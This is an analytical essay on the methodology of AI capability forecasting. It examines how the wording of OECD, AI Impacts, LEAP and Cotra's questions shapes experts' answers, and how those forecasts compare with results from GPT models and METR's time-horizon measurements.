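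Organisers can still reduce the planning fallacy. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues eliminated the optimistic bias by telling people to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. An AI survey could ask each expert to name two or three comparable projects and say how long each took before giving a probability. In 2026 the comparisons should be recent, because a project that human programmers completed in 2021 may now make the expert too pessimistic.

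### Writing the time limit

Organisers can shorten the window, set a cut-off date for techniques or ask for two answers.

A three-month window requires the smallest change to the question and leaves little room for new techniques. But it lowers the answer for tasks that need slow work, such as collecting data or testing a system on unfamiliar cases. In the example, it reduced the answer with frozen techniques from 20% to 2%. An employer who could wait a year would learn almost nothing from the 2%. The results would also be hard to compare with the OECD's ratings from 2016 and 2021, which allowed a year. Organisers might have to shorten the window again whenever progress sped up.

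A cut-off date, like the one in the expense-claim question, still gives the team its full year. This is the better choice for measuring the state of the art, which is what the OECD wanted, but the answer will usually understate what an employer could have by the end of the year. The answer also becomes outdated quickly. The OECD published the September 2022 ratings in 2023, when the techniques the fourth specialist had judged were several months old.

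Asking for two answers avoids having to choose between these purposes. The expert gives the chance of success with the techniques and models of the first day, then the chance if the team may use anything that becomes available during the year. If the invented expert answers 20% and 60%, the organisers can work out how likely she thinks a usable advance is in the cases where the original techniques fall short:

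$$\frac{0.60-0.20}{1-0.20}=0.50.$$

They can compare this figure between experts to see whether a disagreement is about existing techniques or the pace of progress. The specialist with the lowest ratings in 2022 would probably have given a low first answer and a much higher second one. Any expert whose second answer is lower than the first has misunderstood the question, because the team can ignore any extra options that don't help.

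Rating each of the 56 numeracy items twice would take more of the experts' time. They would give 112 ratings, about as many as the 2021 panel gave for literacy and numeracy together. Organisers could instead ask for the frozen-technique rating on every item and the other rating only once, for the whole test. That would add one question to the survey, but it would not show which items the experts expected new techniques to solve.

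## Comparing the answers with forecasts that set no limits

An expert's two answers both assume that a team makes the effort. One limits the team to techniques available on the first day, and the other also allows techniques that appear during the year. But most readers of an expert survey want an unconditional forecast. A ministry planning its schools, for example, needs to know what machines will do, which may differ from what they would do if somebody paid for the work.

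### From an answer to a forecast

Suppose an expert is thinking about the expense-claim system and the end of 2027. She gives a team that makes the stated effort an 80% chance of passing the test, and she sees a 30% chance that some team will make it. If none does, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that general progress will suffice, because some company may release a model that can settle the claims without special preparation. Write $e$ for the chance of a dedicated effort, $s$ for the chance of success given that effort, and $g$ for the chance that general progress suffices without it. As in the bar-chart example, her forecast is then

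$$e\,s + (1-e)\,g = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

The same formula can locate a disagreement. If a colleague accepts her 80% and her 20% but forecasts 70% overall, he must put the chance of an effort at

$$e = \frac{0.70-0.20}{0.80-0.20} \approx 0.83.$$

The two of them agree about AI but disagree about what companies will fund, so arguing about language models would not settle their disagreement.

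How much the effort matters depends on what happens without it. The next table keeps the 80% and varies the other two figures.

| Chance of a dedicated effort | Forecast if general progress has a 20% chance | Forecast if general progress has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 71% |
| 30% | 38% | 73% |
| 90% | 74% | 79% |

A forecast that sets no limits is mostly a guess about funding when general progress is unlikely to be enough for the task. If general progress will probably be enough, an expert can be badly wrong about funding and still be nearly right about the outcome. Funding therefore tends to matter less to the forecast as general models improve. It also tends to matter less in longer forecasts, because the rest of the field has more time to make progress.

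All three figures have to refer to the same deadline and the same effort. If the question specifies USD 1 million and a laboratory solves the task by spending USD 100 million, that success belongs to the branch without the stated effort. So $g$ has to cover better-funded projects as well as lucky by-products, and an expert who thinks only of by-products will set it too low.

### Two readings of "if"

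The 80% in the formula is easy to misinterpret because it could be the answer to either of two questions. The first is whether the effort would work if someone spent the money, where the questioner simply assumes the spending. The second is whether it worked, given that someone chose to spend the money. The answers can differ because laboratories choose projects that they expect to succeed.

Suppose the expert thinks the task is equally likely to be ripe, with a 90% chance of success for a team that tries, or unripe, with a 30% chance. She can't tell which, but laboratories know more than she does. She thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them will fund the project if it is ripe and a 10% chance if it is not, which makes the overall chance of an effort 30%. If she learns that a laboratory has put up the money, she should raise her estimate that the task is ripe to

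$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.1} = \frac{0.25}{0.30} \approx 0.83,$$

and her chance of success to 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3, or 80%. But if a ministry simply orders the project, the order contains no news about ripeness. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%.

The OECD told experts to imagine an effort on every item in the test, so it was asking for something like the 60%. The linking formula requires the 80%. Putting the answer to a time-and-budget question straight into the formula gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%, instead of 38%. The same mistake can also make the forecast too high. If a public agency pays only for projects that companies have already turned down, its spending is a sign that the task is hard, and success is less likely when the agency chooses to spend than when the spending is ordered.

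A decision-maker should usually want the figure for an imposed effort. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) that officials underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether any action would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under different levels of investment. This is good advice if the question is clear about whether the investment is a policy or a piece of evidence.

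Published conditional forecasts often don't specify whether the condition is meant as a cause of the outcome or only as evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting, gave an 8% chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that two years would bring as much as the six from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. A world with such systems is probably one in which AI was already advancing quickly, so the systems themselves would not account for the whole ten-point increase.

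The two figures allow a rough check. Someone who held both views could consistently give the scenario a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%, because anything higher would by itself push their overall figure above 8%. Group medians need not satisfy this limit exactly, but organisers can apply it to each respondent's answers and query the ones that fail.

### What the OECD's experts projected for 2026

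The OECD's projections come closest to a comparison on identical items, because its experts rated test questions for the present and for a later year. In 2016, only three of the 11 experts (Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser) gave ratings for ten years ahead. In 2021, all 11 members of the new panel gave ratings for five years ahead, so both groups were predicting 2026. The OECD combined their answers by simple majority.

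| Questions | Projection for 2026, made in 2016 | Projection for 2026, made in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

The 2016 column is weak evidence that five years of progress removed all doubt. PIAAC has only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, and the only way to get 40% from six or fewer questions is two out of five. With three voters, two decide each question. If Davis and Graesser had both changed their minds on one question, the score would have risen to 60%.

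These three were also the panel's most sceptical members about AI's numeracy. Their forecast of 40% for 2026 was lower than the score the full group gave AI for the same questions in 2016, so the experts differed by more than the progress the sceptics expected in a decade. A reader who saw only these two published numbers would wrongly conclude that the experts expected AI to get worse at mathematics.

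The 100% in 2021 only means that more experts expected success than failure on every question with a majority, which allows for several dissenters on each one. The four specialists of 2022 each gave a single rating for the whole test in five years' time instead of projecting item by item, and a majority vote on one question can hardly produce anything but 0% or 100%. Their five years, counted from September 2022, end in 2027, although the OECD reports the result as a projection for 2026.

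The OECD's chapter on the projections doesn't specify whether they kept the development limits. It describes the 2016 task as rating AI's "potential performance" for 2026, which suggests that the experts kept the hypothetical time and budget limits and changed only the techniques. Elsewhere it describes the 2021 task as predicting how AI capabilities would evolve, which sounds like an ordinary forecast. If the limits applied, a "yes" means that a team in 2026 could build a system that answers the question. In an ordinary forecast, a "yes" means that AI will be able to answer it, so the expert also has to consider whether anyone will choose to build such a system.

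When the figure is 100%, the difference between "could a team do it?" and "will anyone have done it?" matters little, at least for this test. An expert who expects general models to read charts and solve word problems by 2026 can say "yes" to both, because the only dedicated effort left is giving the model the question. The difference matters a good deal for the 2016 figures. Someone who in 2016 expected the task to still require a million-dollar project in 2026 might have said "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

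The OECD gives two reasons for cutting the horizon from ten years to five. AI changes so fast that shorter projections are likely to be more precise, and the experts said that they often predict three to five years ahead when they apply for research grants. A grant application predicts what a team will achieve if it gets the money. Writing applications should therefore help scientists answer time-and-budget questions, but it gives them no experience of estimating whether the money will come or what the field will do without it.

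### Numeracy, which nobody had paid for

The experts said that numeracy lagged for lack of interest and investment, which shows how far results can fall short of what is achievable. In the formula, the two tests had a similar $s$ but a different $e$.

Suppose that within some period a dedicated effort would have an 80% chance of success on either the literacy or the numeracy test, and general progress alone would have a 20% chance. If there is a 90% chance that somebody works seriously on literacy and a 10% chance that somebody works seriously on numeracy, the forecasts are 74% for literacy and 26% for numeracy. An observer who sees only the results will conclude that reading is easy for machines and arithmetic in context is hard.

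Such a gap can close quickly, because interest can change faster than the difficulty of a task. But the remark also exposes an inconsistency in the experts' ratings. The OECD asked them to assume the investment would be made, so a past lack of interest should have lowered a rating only where it had left the team with weaker techniques or less data to start from. If some experts marked numeracy down simply because nobody was working on it, they were giving an unconditional forecast that left out the assumed investment.

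### "Feasible" in the AI Impacts surveys

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to remove the funding question while still asking for dates. The survey covered 39 tasks, and respondents estimated when they would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once any of the labs with the most resources would need less than a year to get AI to do it. The instructions included the sentence "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." In terms of the formula, respondents set $e$ aside and estimated the year in which $s$ would reach some level.

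Because the question sets no budget, a respondent who gives a late date may expect the techniques to arrive late, or may expect them soon but the necessary spending late. With a fixed budget, these would be separate judgements.

The survey's great advantage over the OECD's panels is its size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 authors and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would not be especially likely to answer. They paid respondents and, before the survey, had test respondents think aloud while answering. About 15% of those invited took part. Each respondent gave dates for only four tasks, so there were about 250 estimates per task.

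Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. The organisers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curves gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and folding laundry.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. But 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016 had later dates by 2023. Most of these tasks probably didn't become harder to reach during seven years of rapid progress, so either the 2016 respondents were too optimistic or the later ones had a stricter idea of what would count as achieving them.

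#### The effect of fixing the years

Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated a year for each. The other half received fixed years and estimated a probability for each. Both groups were describing the same kind of belief, so their answers should have matched.

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw survey answers about when this will happen.

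| What respondents received | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

People who chose the years put a 50% chance at 20 years. People who chose the probabilities gave a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% at 40. After curve-fitting and averaging, the organisers found nearly the same ratio, with 50% at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The difference comes from the wording rather than from who was in each group, because the organisers assigned the versions at random.

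The OECD's question resembles the version with fixed years, since it gives a period and asks for a probability. If the same effect applies, the OECD's experts would have sounded more optimistic if they had been asked how long a team would need for a 50% chance of success. Nobody has tested this on a time-and-budget question. Until somebody does, comparing a 50% probability from one survey with a median date from another partly means comparing question formats.

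#### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of labour almost 70 years later, in 2116. Full automation meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. This second contrast is stranger than the first because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better ought to be able to do every job.

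Respondents to both survey questions were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and an occupation counted as automatable once machines "could be built" to do it. The later date therefore should not include time for employers and regulators to catch up. Sarma and colleagues' claim that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability conflicts with this wording. But if professional analysts can misread the definition, busy respondents may have done so too.

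The wording makes the gap more puzzling. The condition "could be built" is met before anyone builds anything, whereas the question about tasks refers to what machines "can accomplish". Someone who reads both questions strictly should therefore give an earlier date for occupations than for tasks.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no firm explanation but notes two differences. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, came after a warm-up in which respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured "every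 task" in the abstract. The OECD's experience with the bar charts also suggests this, since experts' answers depended on what they had in mind.

Adamczewski found that newspapers covering the survey mostly report the earlier date. He prefers to pool the two questions. His pooled median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is defensible if the two questions describe the same event, but if the two groups imagined different things, a midpoint between them may not match any expert's opinion. His suggestion to also show the spread of answers is easier to accept. For 2048, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

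#### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the main figures. The organisers invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. The forecast date for machines outdoing humans at every task moved to 2042, and the date for full automation of occupations moved to 2098. The gap between the two narrowed from 69 years to 56.

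In 2016 the corresponding date for tasks was 2061, or 45 years ahead. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years ahead. The expected wait had shrunk by 27 years in eight years, so either respondents were repeatedly surprised or the people who replaced them in the sample had different views.

The organisers believe that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. This would be a minor flaw for most survey questions, but it is serious for those about what is "feasible". The definition of that word depends on what the best-resourced labs could do within a year, which the researchers missing from the survey are best placed to know.

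### Cotra's route from computing to a date

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey have to combine techniques, money and time in their heads. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote out a calculation that combined all three to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

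Cotra first estimated how much computing a project would need to train such a system with the techniques of 2020. This is close to a time-and-budget question, except that the budget is the unknown. She assumed a large, dedicated project lasting roughly two to five years, and her answer was a probability distribution that covers many orders of magnitude. The method is called "biological anchors" because the estimates rest on comparisons with biology. The low end is the computing that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the high end is the amount that all nervous systems performed in the course of evolution. The estimates in between are based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need.

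Cotra then asked when somebody could afford it. Let $C$ be the computing required with 2020 techniques, $a(t)$ the fraction of it still required in year $t$ as algorithms improve, $M(t)$ the largest sum that anyone would spend on one training run, and $k(t)$ the computing that a dollar buys. The system becomes affordable in the first year when

$$M(t)\,k(t) \ge C\,a(t).$$

An example with invented round numbers shows how the trends produce a date. Suppose the system needs a billion times more computing than the largest project of 2020 could buy, a gap of about 30 doublings. If spending doubles every two years, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year and closes after 23 years, in 2043. If spending never rises, the gap shrinks by only 0.8 doublings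 a year and the date moves to 2057.

Spending accounts for the 14-year difference. A forecast has to include this effect, which a time-and-budget question with a fixed sum leaves out. Treating funding this way is more useful than using the single probability $e$ when the issue is how much somebody will spend rather than whether anybody will. It also lets a critic accept the estimate of the computing needed and replace only the trend in spending.

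The rates in the example are close to the ones Cotra used, which turned out to be too slow. With the faster estimates given earlier, of 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute and a 3.2-fold annual improvement in algorithms, the gap closes by almost four doublings a year. The same billionfold shortfall disappears after about eight years, in late 2027 or 2028. A forecaster could therefore estimate the original requirement perfectly and still get the date wrong by 15 years by misjudging the trends. The 2027 or 2028 date is worthless as a prediction, because the starting gap is invented.

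Cotra revised the forecast within two years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists a median of 2052 for the biological anchors model and 2040 for Cotra's own median in 2022. Events have provided less evidence about the biological comparisons themselves. Testing them would require knowing how much computing transformative AI takes with 2020 techniques, and nobody will run that project now that better techniques exist. The OECD's unanswered numeracy question from December 2021 has the same problem on a smaller scale.

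### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters mostly ask what will happen, without specifying how much effort goes into development. The most systematic example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Many of LEAP's questions concern how much AI will be used, not just what it will be able to do. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, Portfolio reports, while the public's median estimate is 10%. To answer, an expert has to forecast the technology, its price and employers' habits. The panel's median expert also expected annual private investment in AI worldwide to reach USD 260 billion by 2030, double the 2024 figure. An organiser could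 combine investment forecasts like this with time-and-budget answers, though LEAP's questions don't specify which tasks the money will go to.

In one LEAP question, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for events. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the average answers as the chance of each scenario, giving 23% to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer, and 28% to slow progress. A reader correctly objected in the comments that this misdescribed the question. The averages don't show how likely the experts thought each scenario was, because two experts with different views could both answer 23% for "rapid". One might be certain that 23% of panellists will choose it and most will not, and might think rapid progress almost impossible. The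 other might see a 23% chance that everybody chooses it.

The table lists some of these forecasts beside the conditional ones. The Metaculus entry comes from an online platform where volunteers make and update forecasts.

| Made in | Forecast of | What it assumes about effort | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI answering all PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions | Unclear | 2026 or earlier |
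| 2023 | Machines outdoing humans at every task (AI Impacts) | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| 2023 | Full automation of occupations (AI Impacts) | Machines "could be built" | 2116 |
| 2024 | Machines outdoing humans at every task (AI Impacts) | As in 2023 | 2042 |
| 2025 | General human-level AI (Metaculus) | None stated | 2031 |
| 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

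The last entry is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which counts AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it was likely to happen in 2027. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

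The dates in the table are for different milestones and come from different groups, so their steady movement towards the present exaggerates how much opinion has changed. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower target than AI that can do every human task, and forecasters who choose to publish on the subject may expect earlier dates than the average conference author. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

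For automated AI research, a conditional answer and an unconditional forecast should be nearly the same. The largest AI companies want such a system and are spending heavily to get one, so $e$ is close to 1 unless they or their governments decide to hold back, the exception Lifland and colleagues include in their forecast. For the expense-claim system, the two should be far apart, because a company might find it cheap to build and profitable to run but still not build it before a general model makes the project unnecessary.

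## Checking the answers against real systems

A forecast that names a year can be checked when that year arrives, but a forecast based on a fixed development time and budget can be checked only if somebody spends that time and money. Nobody spent a year and USD 1 million developing a system for the OECD's literacy test, so the experts who disagreed about the bar charts in 2021 will never find out which of them was right.

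Systems that nobody has prepared for a test still provide some evidence. If a model that was available when the imaginary team would have started work correctly answers a question an expert has rated, the team would have succeeded too, because it could have submitted the model unchanged. A wrong answer doesn't settle whether the team would have succeeded, because it is unknown how much a year of work would have improved the model.

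| Unprepared model | Expert said the team would succeed | Expert said the team would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | Expert was right | Expert was wrong |
| Fails | Untested | Untested |

Only pessimists can lose this kind of test. Someone who says "yes" to everything never will, however foolish some of those answers are.

The model's release date matters too. If a model from 2023 answers a question that experts rated in 2021, this doesn't show that a team could have built a system to answer it with 2021 techniques and USD 1 million. The developer may have used newer methods and far more money.

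### Sixteen science questions

The OECD has directly compared its experts' ratings with a real system once. In 2023 it commissioned AI researchers to test two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PISA questions. Experts had rated sixteen of the science questions in 2022. The OECD compared those ratings with the answers of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released before the experts gave their ratings.

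| Experts' mean rating | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

If a rating above 50% counts as a "yes", the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Their mean ratings on the other three were close to the threshold, at 47%, 55% and 62%. The OECD concluded that experts are uncertain about many things but can correctly judge what current AI can do.

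That is a generous reading. GPT-3.5 solved 12 questions, so someone who said "yes" every time would have been right 12 times, only one fewer than the experts. The experts did pick out two of the four failures while giving only three low ratings. But a person who chose three questions at random would do at least as well about 14% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{1}+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{16}{3}}=\frac{76}{560}\approx 0.14.$$

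Knowing PISA's difficulty levels would also have helped with the predictions. GPT-3.5 solved every question at Levels 1 and 2 and failed only on harder ones. The experts' confidence fell as difficulty rose, so a teacher who knew nothing about AI might have made similar predictions.

A bigger problem is that the OECD told the experts to assume an effort the size of a major commercial AI project, while GPT-3.5 took the test with no preparation. Its four failures don't show that a well-funded team would have failed, so only its 12 successes are fair tests of the ratings. The 55% and 62% ratings that the OECD treats as mistakes may have been sound, and the two low ratings that look correct may have been too low. On the 12 questions GPT-3.5 got right, the experts were right 11 times, and always answering "yes" would have been right all 12 times.

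If anything, the experts seem to have been too cautious. Their confidence averaged 61% over all 20 science questions. If it was similar for these 16, they expected a well-prepared system to solve about ten of them, but a system without preparation solved 12. The difference is only about one standard deviation, so it could be luck, though preparation would probably have raised the score further.

The OECD's conclusion would be safer if it said only that, in 2022, its experts were not wildly optimistic about AI's ability to answer mostly text-based school science questions. The comparison can't show whether they were right about numeracy, where they disagreed far more. To test the ratings properly, the OECD would have had to pay a team to develop a system for the kinds of question that GPT-3.5 got wrong, then test it on new questions of the same kinds.

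### GPT models on the rest of PISA

OECD researchers also tested the two models on reading and mathematics. The reading and science scores below come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and the mathematics scores come from its *Putting AI to the test* (2023).

| PISA subject | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Below both models |
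| Science | 66% | 84% | Below both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The November date is when ChatGPT was released, and most people first used GPT-3.5 through it. Over the next four months, the science score rose by 18 points without anyone adapting a model to the test. An expert in 2022 who assumed the imaginary team could switch to newer models was therefore right to expect a large gain from the switch alone.

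GPT-4's 40% in mathematics is weak support for the experts who gave low numeracy ratings, because nobody had tried to improve GPT-4's performance on such questions. A team with a year could have trained the model on similar problems or connected it to a program that does the arithmetic. The reading scores also don't prove that the 2021 panel was right to say that AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions, because GPT-4 came out 15 months after those ratings and PISA is a different test.

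### The projections that fell due in 2026

In 2021 the experts projected that AI would be able to answer all of PIAAC's literacy and numeracy questions by 2026. That year is almost over, and nobody seems to have published a test of AI models on the PIAAC questions, so the nearest evidence comes from school tests.

The literacy projection is very probably right for text-only questions. GPT-4 answered 85% of the PISA reading questions in early 2023, and general models have improved greatly since.

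Numeracy is harder to judge, because many of the questions contain pictures, maps or charts. For *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) collected 122 PISA questions that can only be answered using an image. They gave each model the instructions, the question and the picture, and another language model marked the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 71% in English. The best model with downloadable weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 69% in English but only 58% in German. Questions about space and geometry, such as how a stack of dice looks from above, were the hardest, with error rates between 50% and 79%.

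Another test from that year used problems from the Kangaroo, a mathematics contest for schools. According to *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), no model came close to human performance on the problems with images. The best was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All of these models are old as of December 2026. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and none of the models that Haller and colleagues tested had the long reasoning step that later raised scores in mathematics. Their results show that the models of 2024 and early 2025 still had trouble with pictures, but they reveal little about what the best models can do now. A current model would probably answer nearly all of the numeracy questions correctly. Any that it got wrong would likely resemble the one with the packaged bottles, where the difficulty is in seeing what the picture shows.

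A result of "nearly all" would be enough to vindicate the experts, because the projection of 100% came from majority votes. An expert who is 95% sure about each of the 113 questions should still expect about six failures and, if failures are independent, has only a 0.3% chance of seeing a perfect score.

The OECD has the questions and could run the test in an afternoon. If a model writes 5,000 tokens per question, the whole test would take 565,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of USD 40 per million output tokens, this would cost about USD 23, excluding input. The result would show whether AI can answer the questions in 2026, but not whether a team could have achieved this in 2022 with USD 1 million.

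### How the AI Impacts milestones turned out

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys predicted when milestones would become feasible for one of the best-resourced labs. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked 32 of these predictions in 2023 with three judges, who decided whether AI had met particular milestones. He admits the grading is subjective. The next table compares his dates with the median forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

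| Status in 2023 | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved before the forecast date | 6 | 9 |
| Achieved in the forecast year | 2 | 0 |
| Achieved up to a year late | 3 | 0 |
| Not achieved, forecast date passed | 5 | 0 |
| Not achieved, forecast date not yet passed | 16 | 23 |

Alexander counts six late milestones for 2016, while this table has eight, presumably because he treats near misses differently. His two lists also differ on whether AI had matched humans at transcribing speech and learned to build a 3D model of a scene from a video. If it had done both, the 2022 survey has 11 early milestones instead of nine.

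On Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents were too early about as often as too late, which he finds astonishingly accurate. They put high-school history essays in the right year, 2023. The 2022 respondents look much worse, but the table exaggerates the contrast. The earliest of their median dates was 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could have arrived earlier than they forecast but not later.

Other details make the 2022 group's forecasts look worse. Respondents had given eight of the nine achievements less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. AI had reached three of the milestones before the survey began, including winning at poker in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. ChatGPT met another five about three months after the survey closed, but respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones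 had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were accurate partly by luck, because progress happened to match the numbers they tend to choose.

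The comparisons so far treat the answers as forecasts of what AI would do, but respondents were asked what would be feasible. The difference matters most for the five overdue milestones. One of them is beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which the 2016 respondents expected by 2020. The best-resourced labs have little reason to devote a year to Angry Birds, so the fact that no AI has reached this milestone doesn't show that they couldn't have done it. A milestone that AI reached a year late may also have been feasible on time. Under the definition respondents were given, six of the 2016 forecasts were demonstrably too late, and nobody can show that any was too early.

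The grading also stops in 2023, and AI has since met more of the milestones. For example, AI has proved new theorems good enough for leading mathematics journals. The median respondent expected this in 2066 when asked in 2016, and in 2037 when asked in 2022.

Forecasts with a clear outcome can build a track record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both groups of questions, though the margin was about 30% smaller for AI. Time-and-budget questions have no comparable record because almost nobody has carried out the projects they describe.

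### Tests that record the effort

Some evaluators measure the work they put into getting a model to perform, and a few publish the amount. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at METR. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, and timed skilled people doing them. They then ran AI agents on each task about eight times. An agent here is a model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results.

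METR summarises each agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (for a person) at which the agent succeeds half the time. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the agent's horizon, the fitted chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly the agent gets worse as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

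Kwa and colleagues spent only two to three engineer-weeks each adapting scaffolding to o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the other models the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. They developed the scaffolds on separate tasks, much as the OECD's imaginary team would prepare for a test without seeing its questions. For an engineer who earns USD 200,000 a year, three weeks come to about USD 12,000, or just over 1% of the OECD's budget. Kwa and colleagues say that this kind of work can make a very large difference and call their results a reasonable lower bound. Their results are therefore consistent with an expert's view that a team with a full year could get o1 to do tasks twice as long.

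METR also recorded running costs, which the OECD left out of its question. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would earn for the same task, at about USD 144 an hour. In a smaller experiment with real changes to METR's own code, the maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to check each attempt, which costs about USD 8 at the same hourly rate. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and an agent succeeds half the time at USD 14 per attempt. An employer would need two attempts per success on average, so a finished task would cost 2 × (14 + 8) = USD 44 instead of USD 144.

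Runs were cheap enough that an employer could afford to let the agents work for longer. All the models did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving well before they reached their limit, so more running time with the same scaffold would have achieved little. Better scaffolds, or many attempts with a way of choosing the best, might have achieved more.

The horizon also depends heavily on the pass mark. It is four to six times shorter if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. For o3, that means roughly 20 to 30 minutes instead of 110. Two of the OECD's experts could give very different answers just because they had different pass marks in mind.

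Direct tests have their own problems. Software marks METR's tasks, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, whereas office work is often vague and unforgiving. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found that each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. One of the real changes to METR's code added simple comments to ten files. The maintainers made it in five minutes, but the three models failed in about 30 attempts. Testing people for comparison is also expensive, since METR needed more than 2,500 hours of their work.

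METR's study doesn't test the same model after different amounts of preparation. An evaluator could measure an agent after one, four and sixteen engineer-weeks and see whether the score was still rising. That would show how much extra preparation improves the score, which the OECD's experts had to guess.

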